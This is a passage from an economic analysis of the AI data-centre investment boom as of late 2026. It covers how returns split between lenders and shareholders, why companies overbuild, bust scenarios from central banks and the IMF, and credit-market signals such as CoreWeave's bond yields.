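Aldasoro and colleagues observed in January 2026 that AI share prices had risen far beyond what debt markets implied. Both markets could be right, because shareholders' returns depend mostly on the outcome of 600, while lenders care mostly about the outcome of 40. If the best outcome rose to 720 and the worst fell to 20, the project's expected value would stay at 120. But a lender who had already agreed to a repayment of 65 could expect only 38, and the shareholders would gain what the lender lost.

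The example fits a neocloud, or a developer without a rich guarantor, much better than it fits a hyperscaler, which can repay its lenders from its other businesses.

### Why companies build anyway

Managers also consider the risk of building too little. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September 2025 that "misspending a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side", as Fortune (2025) reported. He worried that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, might prove possible while Meta was building too slowly. Meta can risk overspending more easily than most companies because of its advertising profits.

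Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more cautious. Companies have to commit money one to two years before they know their sales, a problem he calls the "cone of uncertainty", according to The Decoder. In a February 2026 interview, he imagined buying enough computing for $1 trillion of revenue and earning $800 billion. "There's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt", he said (Fortune, 2026). A lab that planned for tenfold yearly growth and got fivefold would fail too, so he preferred to risk having too little computing.

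Anthropic has since run into both problems. It had too little computing capacity and bought more at short notice for a high price. But if its third-quarter growth rate continued for a year, it would grow about 4.7-fold, slightly below the rate in Amodei's warning, and it has $895 billion of commitments to meet.

Carpinelli and colleagues also see risks in building too much and in building too little. Companies that build too little may have to offer slower or less reliable services and lose customers to competitors with spare machines.

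Executives often defend early building as a way to keep an option open. An option is the right, without the duty, to do something later. Suppose the project's cost of 100 consists of 40 for the site and power and 60 for chips, and that the company can buy the chips after it learns how strong demand is. If demand is weak, it buys none and loses the 40:

Expected gain = 0.1 × (600 − 60) + 0.3 × (120 − 60) − 40 = 32

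The comparable figure for building everything at once is 20. The option is therefore a good reason to secure land and power early but buy the chips late. Waiting to buy the chips works only if they are still available and rivals have not taken the customers.

In Wachter and Wachter's model, it makes sense for companies to buy capacity early. If productivity has a 50% chance of jumping next year, they want about $3 trillion of capital in place instead of $1.7 trillion, because they couldn't build it in time after the jump. If the jump doesn't come, they have far more capital than they need.

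Rivalry pushes companies to spend even more. Suppose five companies compete for a market worth 100, and each wins the same share of the market as its share of total spending. If each spends 10, each wins 20 and makes a profit of 10. But if one raises its spending to 20, it wins a third of the market and makes about 13, while the others' profits fall to about 7. Each therefore has a reason to spend more, until all are spending 16 and making 4. If the market then turns out to be worth 50, every company loses 6. At the original spending of 10, they would all have broken even.

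*The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, analyses a fuller version of this contest using company accounts and disclosed deals. It estimates that competition pushes AI investment to about 1.5 times the level that would be best for society, or about three times if demand responds less to price. Debt and early commitments also make a bust more likely. Both estimates depend on the assumption that a few winners will take most of the market. The BIS's annual report adds that shortages of power and chips may increase overbuilding, because companies sign long contracts to secure supplies.

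Wachter and Wachter test the idea by assuming that each company expects to be the only survivor. Amazon would then break even on its spending if its AI business became 2.0 times as productive, while Oracle's would have to become 6.1 times as productive. So even under this generous assumption, some companies are taking much more risk than others. They also note that cautious managers, or firms protecting a monopoly, might build too little.

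### When users gain what builders lose

The contest example counts only the companies' profits. A company's private return is what it earns, while the social return also includes what everyone else gains or loses. If a data centre costs 100 and earns 80, its owner loses 20. If its customers would have paid up to 130 for the same computing, they gain 50, and society as a whole gains 30.

Inventors usually keep very little of what their inventions are worth. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured about 2% of the social value of their innovations since the late 1940s, and that most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. If AI follows this pattern, it could be extremely valuable and still be a poor investment for those who built its data centres.

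A company can also profit without adding much to society. Suppose a new data centre costs 100 and earns 120, but 70 of that comes from customers who would otherwise have used a rival's equally good service. Its owner gains 20, but builders as a group lose 50 because only 50 of the revenue is new. Lower prices may benefit customers and offset part of this loss.

Ansar and colleagues distrusted claims about wider benefits and recommended judging infrastructure by one simple measure, such as traffic or revenue. They cited Roger Vickerman's finding that wider benefits, where they exist, typically add only 10 to 20% to a transport project's direct benefits.

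AI prices are falling while use grows, so a data centre owner can keep every machine busy and still not earn enough to cover its costs.

Cash is the right test of whether a loan is safe, and the test that matters most for a bust, because a borrower cannot repay a bank with the money its customers save. It is a poor test of whether society should have built the data centres, especially when a price war is moving the benefits from owners to users. But Ansar and colleagues' scepticism about wider benefits is still useful, because the prospect of superintelligence could justify almost any amount of spending, and no set of accounts could show that the spending was excessive.

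### What if AI succeeds very quickly?

Even if AI were a great success, it would not pay off for every builder or lender. The BIS's annual report simulates four paths for the economy. If AI changes little, growth stays at 2% a year. If it brings a bounded improvement, growth rises permanently by a fixed amount. If AI improves itself and automates most work, growth keeps accelerating. In the fourth path, a "demand bottleneck", AI displaces so many workers that too few people can afford what it produces. Growth rises for some years, then falls below its old rate. The technology works in this case, but companies still build more capacity than they can sell.

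If growth accelerated, the investment as a whole would pay off. Wachter and Wachter calculate that if two more jumps in productivity came by 2030, American GDP would end up 58% higher than without AI. Companies would then be spending about $3.2 trillion a year on AI capital. That demand could easily fill today's data centres, and their grid connections would be especially valuable.

Even so, chips bought earlier might do badly, because fast progress could also produce much better chips. Suppose an old chip rents for $3 an hour and costs $0.40 an hour to run. A new one does five times the work and rents for $5 an hour. Customers would then pay no more than $1 an hour for the old chip, and its owner's margin would fall from $2.60 to $0.60. Rents would fall this far only if manufacturers could make enough of the new chips. While supply fell short, owners of old chips could keep charging high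 rents, as they did for most of 2026. Rapid progress therefore helps owners of existing chips most when better chips are scarce.

Success would probably also raise interest rates. People who expect to be much richer save less, and companies compete for money to invest. In the BIS's simulations, the natural rate of interest (the rate that keeps an economy at full employment with stable inflation) rises in both the bounded and accelerating cases. In the demand-bottleneck case, it rises at first and then falls below its starting point. How far it moves depends partly on how quickly AI infrastructure becomes obsolete.

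Wachter and Wachter estimate that the safe interest rate would rise by about half a percentage point. The extra return investors require on shares would rise by about three points, because shares would pay best in a boom, when their owners were rich and needed the money least. If a company's required return went from 10% to 13.5%, the present value of a steady income would fall by 7% over four years and by 20% over 20 years. Longer-lived assets such as buildings and power lines would therefore lose more value than chips, unless their income rose too.

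Some of AI's financiers could therefore lose money because AI succeeded. A landlord with a fixed 15-year rent and a loan due after five years would have to refinance at a higher rate and could not raise the rent. The SPV that owns Meta's Louisiana campus has avoided this problem by borrowing at a fixed rate until 2049, but its bondholders would get less for their bonds if they sold them after rates rose.

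## How bad could a bust be, and are there signs of one?

If AI revenue fell far short of expectations, the American economy would probably stall or enter a mild recession. A deeper downturn would probably require a wider credit crisis as well. Stopping data-centre construction would cost the United States fairly little, because most of the equipment comes from abroad, but a crash in share prices could cost several times as much. In autumn 2026 some of the weakest AI borrowers ran into trouble and AI shares fell sharply, yet most other companies could still borrow on nearly the same terms as before.

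### How the damage would spread

Companies building data centres would cut their orders first. If American data-centre spending fell back to its old trend, the direct loss would be about 0.3% of GDP on Furman's assumptions. The loss could soon be larger, because spending forecasts have risen. In December 2025 analysts expected the hyperscalers' capital spending in 2028 to be less than $600 billion. By July 2026 they expected more than $1 trillion, according to that month's *Financial Stability Report* from the Bank of England. If weak revenue pushed spending back down to the earlier forecast, the hyperscalers would spend over $400 billion a year less. American producers would lose about $100 billion of that if imports made up 75% of the spending.

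Falling share prices would probably do more harm. AI companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, compared with a quarter in 2022. If their shares halved and every other share held its price, the index would fall by 25%. Gita Gopinath, formerly second-in-command at the IMF, estimated in October 2025 that a crash as deep as the one after 2000 would cost American households over $20 trillion. A common rule of thumb is that people spend about three cents a year less for each dollar of wealth they lose:

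Lost spending ≈ 0.03 × $20 trillion = $600 billion a year, or 1.8% of GDP

Gopinath estimated that a crash would cut growth by about two percentage points, before counting any fall in investment. The American economy normally grows by about 2% a year, so such a crash would bring growth close to zero, and a halt in data-centre building would push it lower. The three-cent rule is rough, because rich households own most shares and may hardly change their spending. Furman's model gives a much smaller loss if only the gains on AI shares disappear.

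Borrowed money can make a fall in share prices steeper. Some exchange-traded funds promise investors a multiple of each day's market return, and these leveraged funds have to sell as prices drop. For example, a fund with $100 from investors might borrow another $100 and hold $200 of shares. If shares fall 10%, it holds $180 and still owes $100, which leaves investors with $80. To hold twice that amount again, it must cut its shares to $160 by selling $20 of them. Such funds held only about $200 billion in the United States in mid-2026, against $15 trillion in ordinary exchange-traded share funds. Hedge funds are a bigger concern. Their balances with the banks that finance their share trading had grown by about 40% in a year, and many had bought the same semiconductor shares.

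Losses on AI debt would affect other businesses mainly by making credit more expensive. Suppose a furniture maker earns $12 million a year before interest and pays 6% on $100 million of loans. If lenders' margins rose by 3.5 percentage points just as it renewed those loans, its annual interest bill would increase from $6 million to $9.5 million. Its profit would fall from $6 million to $2.5 million with no change in sales, and it might cancel a new workshop.

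AI companies account for a small share of existing debt but a large share of new debt. They issued 41% of American high-yield debt in the first half of 2026, excluding refinancing, but made up only 1% of a leading high-yield index at the end of 2025. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, estimated that the share of private credit going to AI investment rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. The Bank of England judged in July that the modest stock of debt had limited the risk so far, but that this was changing fast. The same shortfall in returns would therefore hurt lenders more in 2028 than in 2026.

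Countries that make the hardware would suffer mainly through lost exports. A return to the old trend would cut foreign suppliers' sales by about $330 billion a year. Taiwan's economy is about a thirtieth the size of America's, so if it bore a quarter of that loss, the lost orders would equal 7 to 8% of its GDP. Its output would fall by less, because Taiwanese factories import many of the parts in a server, but the loss would still be many times larger, relative to GDP, than in the United States. AI companies also make up a large part of the Taiwanese and South Korean stock markets, so investors there would lose money at the same time as exporters.

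### What the scenarios assume

The IMF modelled a moderate fall in AI share prices, together with tighter financial conditions, in the January 2026 update to its *World Economic Outlook*. World growth came out 0.4 percentage points lower. The Bank of England's staff assumed something much harsher in July. In their scenario, investors lose faith in AI's productivity and profits, American shares fall 45% over six quarters, credit spreads on company debt widen by 3.5 percentage points, and the dollar falls and stays low. British GDP ends up 2.2 percentage points lower. Credit spreads account for about half of the effect and share prices for about 36%:

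Credit spreads: 0.50 × 2.2 ≈ 1.1 points  
Share prices: 0.36 × 2.2 ≈ 0.8 points

In Britain, where AI companies make up little of the stock market, more expensive credit does more damage than the crash in shares. This result depends on the assumed rise in credit spreads. If spreads did not move and shares fell just as far, the same proportions would give a loss of about 1.1 points instead of 2.2.

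| Scenario | What goes wrong | Result | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, January 2026 | Moderate fall in AI shares, tighter financial conditions | World growth 0.4 points lower | A full crash, and the energy shock later in 2026 |
| Gopinath, October 2025 | Crash as deep as the one after 2000 | American growth about 2 points lower | Any fall in investment |
| Bank of England, July 2026 | American shares down 45%, credit spreads up 3.5 points, weaker dollar | British GDP 2.2 points lower | Trouble in government bond markets |
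| Furman, November 2026 | AI share gains and extra data-centre spending both reverse | American growth 0.5 points lower in the first year, 0.25 in the second | Most of the damage from failed loans |

The results cover different places, and some are changes in growth while the Bank's is a fall in the level of GDP. Even so, they suggest that the damage depends heavily on the size of the shock. Gopinath's estimate for the first year is four times Furman's, mainly because Gopinath assumes that the whole market collapses.

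The Bank of England's most important assumption is that investors keep trading American and British government bonds normally. Its staff acknowledged that the consequences could have been more serious if they did not. Bad news about AI could disturb those markets because many investors expect AI to raise growth, which makes government debt easier to manage. Suppose a government owes 100% of GDP, pays 4% interest and balances its budget apart from interest. If the economy grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, the debt falls by about one percentage point of GDP each year, but if it grows by only 3%, the debt rises by about one point. Lenders who had counted on 5% growth might then demand higher interest.

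Hedge funds cutting their borrowing probably added to a rise in French government bond yields in 2026, though the trouble hardly spread to other countries, according to the November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). The rise had more to do with worries about France's budget and politics than with AI.

The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) focuses more on lenders outside the banking system. Euro-area banks have no material exposure to a fall in the value of AI assets, but they have strong links with funds and insurers that could lose money. The ECB also warned that circular financing makes it hard to judge real customer demand for AI.

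The Federal Reserve was late to start modelling what AI might do to the economy. Its chairman, Kevin Warsh, announced on November 16 that staff had begun, and called the results "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" (Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*). He thought the most accurate scenario was probably one that nobody had drawn yet. The possibilities he described ranged from a long growth boom to mass unemployment caused by automation. In the disappointing case, expected returns turn down, share prices fall, the economy slows and unemployment rises. Warsh did not mention inflation, although many of his colleagues blame data-centre building for raising it (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*). Inflation affects how quickly the Fed could respond to a bust.

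### What would soften the fall

American banks look able to absorb the losses that AI debt alone might cause. A 5% loss on their AI-linked exposure would cost them $50 billion. In the Fed's 2025 stress test, which assumed that share prices halved and unemployment reached 10%, the large banks lost about $550 billion, roughly eleven times as much, and still had more than twice the minimum capital.

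US banks' weak point is interest rates. According to Yicai's summary of the Fed's November report, they still have large unrealised losses on fixed-rate assets, which lose value when long-term rates rise. Falling rates during a bust would reduce those losses, but a sell-off in government bonds would add to them. Britain's banks have also passed tests harsher than the AI scenario. After one round of tests, the Bank of England announced in December 2025 that it would lower the capital they must hold for the first time since the 2008 crisis, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. It kept a separate 2% buffer, which it can release in a downturn so that banks can keep lending.

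The hyperscalers' profits from other businesses are a second cushion, and most of these companies had credit ratings of AA- or better in July. But those profits protect a neocloud's lenders only as far as a hyperscaler has promised to pay, and those promises have grown too. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England estimates the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion.

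Interest-rate cuts may be slow to arrive in a bust. The Fed cut its rate by 4.75 percentage points in 2001, but in autumn 2026 it was raising it. Inflation accelerated in October, and many members of the Fed's rate-setting committee then signalled support for more increases, including one in December. ActionForex's *Fed Minutes Signal More Rate Hikes as AI Fuels Inflation* (2026) reports that officials blamed AI investment for part of the inflation and worried about opaque AI debt. The rate is far enough above zero for the Fed to cut it, if officials are willing.

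A bust would remove some of the Fed's reasons to hesitate over cutting interest rates. Memory chips, electricians and power equipment would become easier to get, and people whose shares had lost value would spend less. Furman estimates that the boom has kept the Fed's rate about 0.35 percentage points higher. But conflict in the Middle East has also raised energy prices, and a fall in data-centre building would do little to lower them. The Fed would probably still cut, but later and by less than in 2001. Long-term rates might not follow, because government bond yields reflect worries about public debt as well as central banks' plans. Those yields were near two-decade highs in several rich countries in November.

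That debt also limits what governments could spend. Unemployment benefits would rise and tax bills would fall without any new law, replacing some of the lost income, but a large stimulus package on top of that would be harder to finance than in 2008. Direct support for the AI industry also looks politically difficult. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the federal government might guarantee borrowing for AI infrastructure, then withdrew the idea within a day. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI. A government might reconsider if a failure threatened computing that its military or hospitals depended on.

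### What happened to lending in autumn 2026

Borrowers around the world sold $113 billion of AI debt in June but only $23 billion in September, a fall of 80%, according to a chart that Parekh published in October. June was an unusually busy month, so the drop looks worse than it was. Minevich (2026), in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*, reports that AI companies had issued nearly $236 billion by the end of May:

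Average month, January to May ≈ 236 / 5 ≈ $47 billion  
September compared with that average ≈ 23 / 47 ≈ 0.49

If the two counts cover the same kinds of debt, September's borrowing was about half the earlier average, even though September is normally a busy month for selling bonds. Neither count matches the Fed's. Morgan Stanley expected about $570 billion of global AI debt in the whole of 2026, but the Fed had already counted more than $680 billion by October.

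CoreWeave had the worst of it. Its shares lost almost a quarter of their value in one week of October, and the yield on its unsecured bonds due in 2031 passed 16%. Minevich, citing Reuters, gives a chance of nearly 63% that the company will default within five years. That number is a way of reading the bond's price. Suppose a safe bond pays 5% and lenders would recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default. The extra 11 points of yield would then cover the expected loss if:

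Chance of default each year ≈ 11% / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 18%  
Chance over five years ≈ 1 − (1 − 0.18)⁵ ≈ 63%

Investors also demand extra return for bearing risk, so the true chance of default is probably lower than prices imply. CoreWeave's chief executive called the price moves irrational. Lenders with a claim on specific chips and contracts are safer than holders of these unsecured bonds.

Even so, investors had reasons to be nervous about CoreWeave. It had $72 billion of liabilities, and it signs leases of 15 years or more on data centres whose capacity it rents out for shorter terms. Nvidia has promised to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity, but the deal is worth $6.3 billion, about 9% of the liabilities.

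Companies that had yet to build much also struggled. SB Energy, which SoftBank controls, needs $174 billion to deliver on its contracts but has not completed a data centre, and its plan to list its shares is on hold. Nebius, another neocloud, had raised perhaps a fifth of the roughly $250 billion its planned sites need. Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August and plans for nearly 500,000. Anthropic can leave its $45 billion contract with Nscale if a large site in West Virginia runs late. Parekh reports that Oracle, a much bigger company, also faced tighter debt markets.

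The data firm RegLayer counted at least 47 large data-centre projects that were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026. More than 1,000 American communities had tried to restrict AI infrastructure, and some utility regulators refused grid connections to developers who did not supply their own power. These obstacles are weak evidence about customer demand for AI. They limit how much excess capacity could be built, but they also leave developers paying interest on sites that earn nothing.

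Meanwhile, strong borrowers could still raise money much as before. The Fed's report, which uses data up to October 28, shows that spreads on investment-grade bonds had hardly changed and those on high-yield bonds had risen slightly. Yicai reports that both were below their long-run median for bonds of similar maturity. The Bank of England expected the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice the previous year's total. Anthropic raised about $81 billion from new shareholders in November, during a sharp fall in technology shares.

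Nvidia lost nearly $2 trillion of market value, over 30%, in the six weeks after its record on October 6. Some of the loss was specific to Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 and was called to testify before Congress. But companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion in one week later that month. The Bank of England found that hedge funds had amplified the moves by cutting their borrowing and that the effects on other markets were limited. Prices then partly recovered.

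Lenders were mostly sorting strong borrowers from weak ones. Minevich expects a wave of distressed projects between 2028 and 2031, but he describes lenders who want higher yields and stricter terms, and writes that the situation "falls short of a debt crisis". There are signs that investors are pulling back from the riskier end of the market. Shares in business development companies had fallen, investors were taking out more money than they put in, and some of these funds were limiting withdrawals.

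Professional investors have become much more worried about AI. In the survey that goes with the Fed's report, 87% of 23 contacts (about 20 people) named AI as a leading risk to the financial system, up from 50% of 20 contacts in the spring (both percentages from Lichtenberg). In the spring edition, the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*, geopolitical tension and an oil shock came first. The change is not purely bad news, because fear of a risk can lead lenders to protect themselves against it.

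### Signs to watch

Credit spreads outside AI are probably the most useful sign of a general bust, because they show whether AI borrowers' losses are raising borrowing costs for other companies. CoreWeave's yield mainly reflects investors' view of CoreWeave itself. The table gives the latest available readings. Its last column is a judgement, because nobody has tested thresholds for a boom like this one.

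| Sign | Latest reading | What would be more worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Credit spreads for companies in general | Below their long-run median in autumn 2026 | A rise of one or two percentage points for borrowers outside AI |
| Yield on CoreWeave's 2031 bonds | Above 16% in October | A missed payment, or similar yields on Oracle's bonds |
| Monthly AI debt issuance | $23 billion in September | Several more months at that level while hyperscalers also struggle to sell bonds |
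| Rent for an Nvidia H100 | $2.74 an hour in actual deals in mid-October | A long fall that reaches the newest chips too |
| Delayed, withdrawn or blocked projects | At least 47 in 2026 | Tenants giving up sites that already have power |
| AWS's quarterly sales as a share of its backlog | 8% in the third quarter | Slower sales while the backlog keeps growing |

A cancelled data-centre deal does not necessarily mean that demand for AI is falling. Microsoft reportedly pulled out of a British data centre that Nscale was planning in Loughton, near London, but it may have been unwilling to wait for electricity, which the grid is not expected to deliver there until the 2030s. Anthropic's decision not to renew its lease on SpaceX's older chips is closer to a test of demand, because those chips already work. If SpaceX can lease them to others at close to its asking price, there is still demand for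 older chips.

Backlog conversion is the rate at which signed contracts turn into sales. Amazon does not publish it, but a rough version is easy to calculate for its cloud division, AWS:

Third quarter of 2026: 46 / 578 ≈ 8%  
Third quarter of 2025: 33 / less than 289 = more than 11%

Some of AWS's sales come from customers without long contracts, so neither figure is exact. The fall probably reflects a rush of contracts for data centres that have yet to open. That would be harmless if the sites opened on time and the customers paid. But a larger share of the expected revenue now lies several years away and depends on the customers still having the money then.

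### Why there might be no general bust

Those who expect no general bust can point out that Americans would lose relatively little if construction stopped. Most of the money goes to suppliers abroad, and some of the workers and credit would move to houses and factories that the boom has crowded out. The largest builders can cover losses on bad investments with profits from businesses unrelated to AI. Lenders and shareholders also lost heavily in the telecoms and shale busts, but the economy had only a mild recession after the first and none after the second.

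American households are also financially stronger than before the 2008 crisis. Their debt has been falling relative to GDP and is below its historical median, and most homeowners have substantial equity in their homes. A fall in technology shares would make some households poorer, but few would lose their homes because of it. British households and companies have low debts by past standards too.

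In the autumn, lenders became choosier while the largest builders were still raising their spending plans, so some weak projects will never go ahead. It is better to drop them before the debt has been spent, and every project that fails to get a loan or a grid connection makes a later glut smaller. If this continues, the boom could end with several years of slower building, some bankrupt neoclouds and disappointed shareholders, while banks keep lending to other borrowers. Parekh expects something like this, with data centres built more slowly than planned.

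This argument is strong and fits what happened to credit spreads, but it is weakest on share prices. Households have little reason to cut their spending when shares fall for a few weeks and then partly recover, but they would if shares lost 45% and stayed down for years. By the end of November, weak demand had not led any big builder to cut its plans, so lenders have yet to face the combination that the Bank of England modelled, in which AI profits disappoint, shares keep falling and credit tightens for everyone at once.
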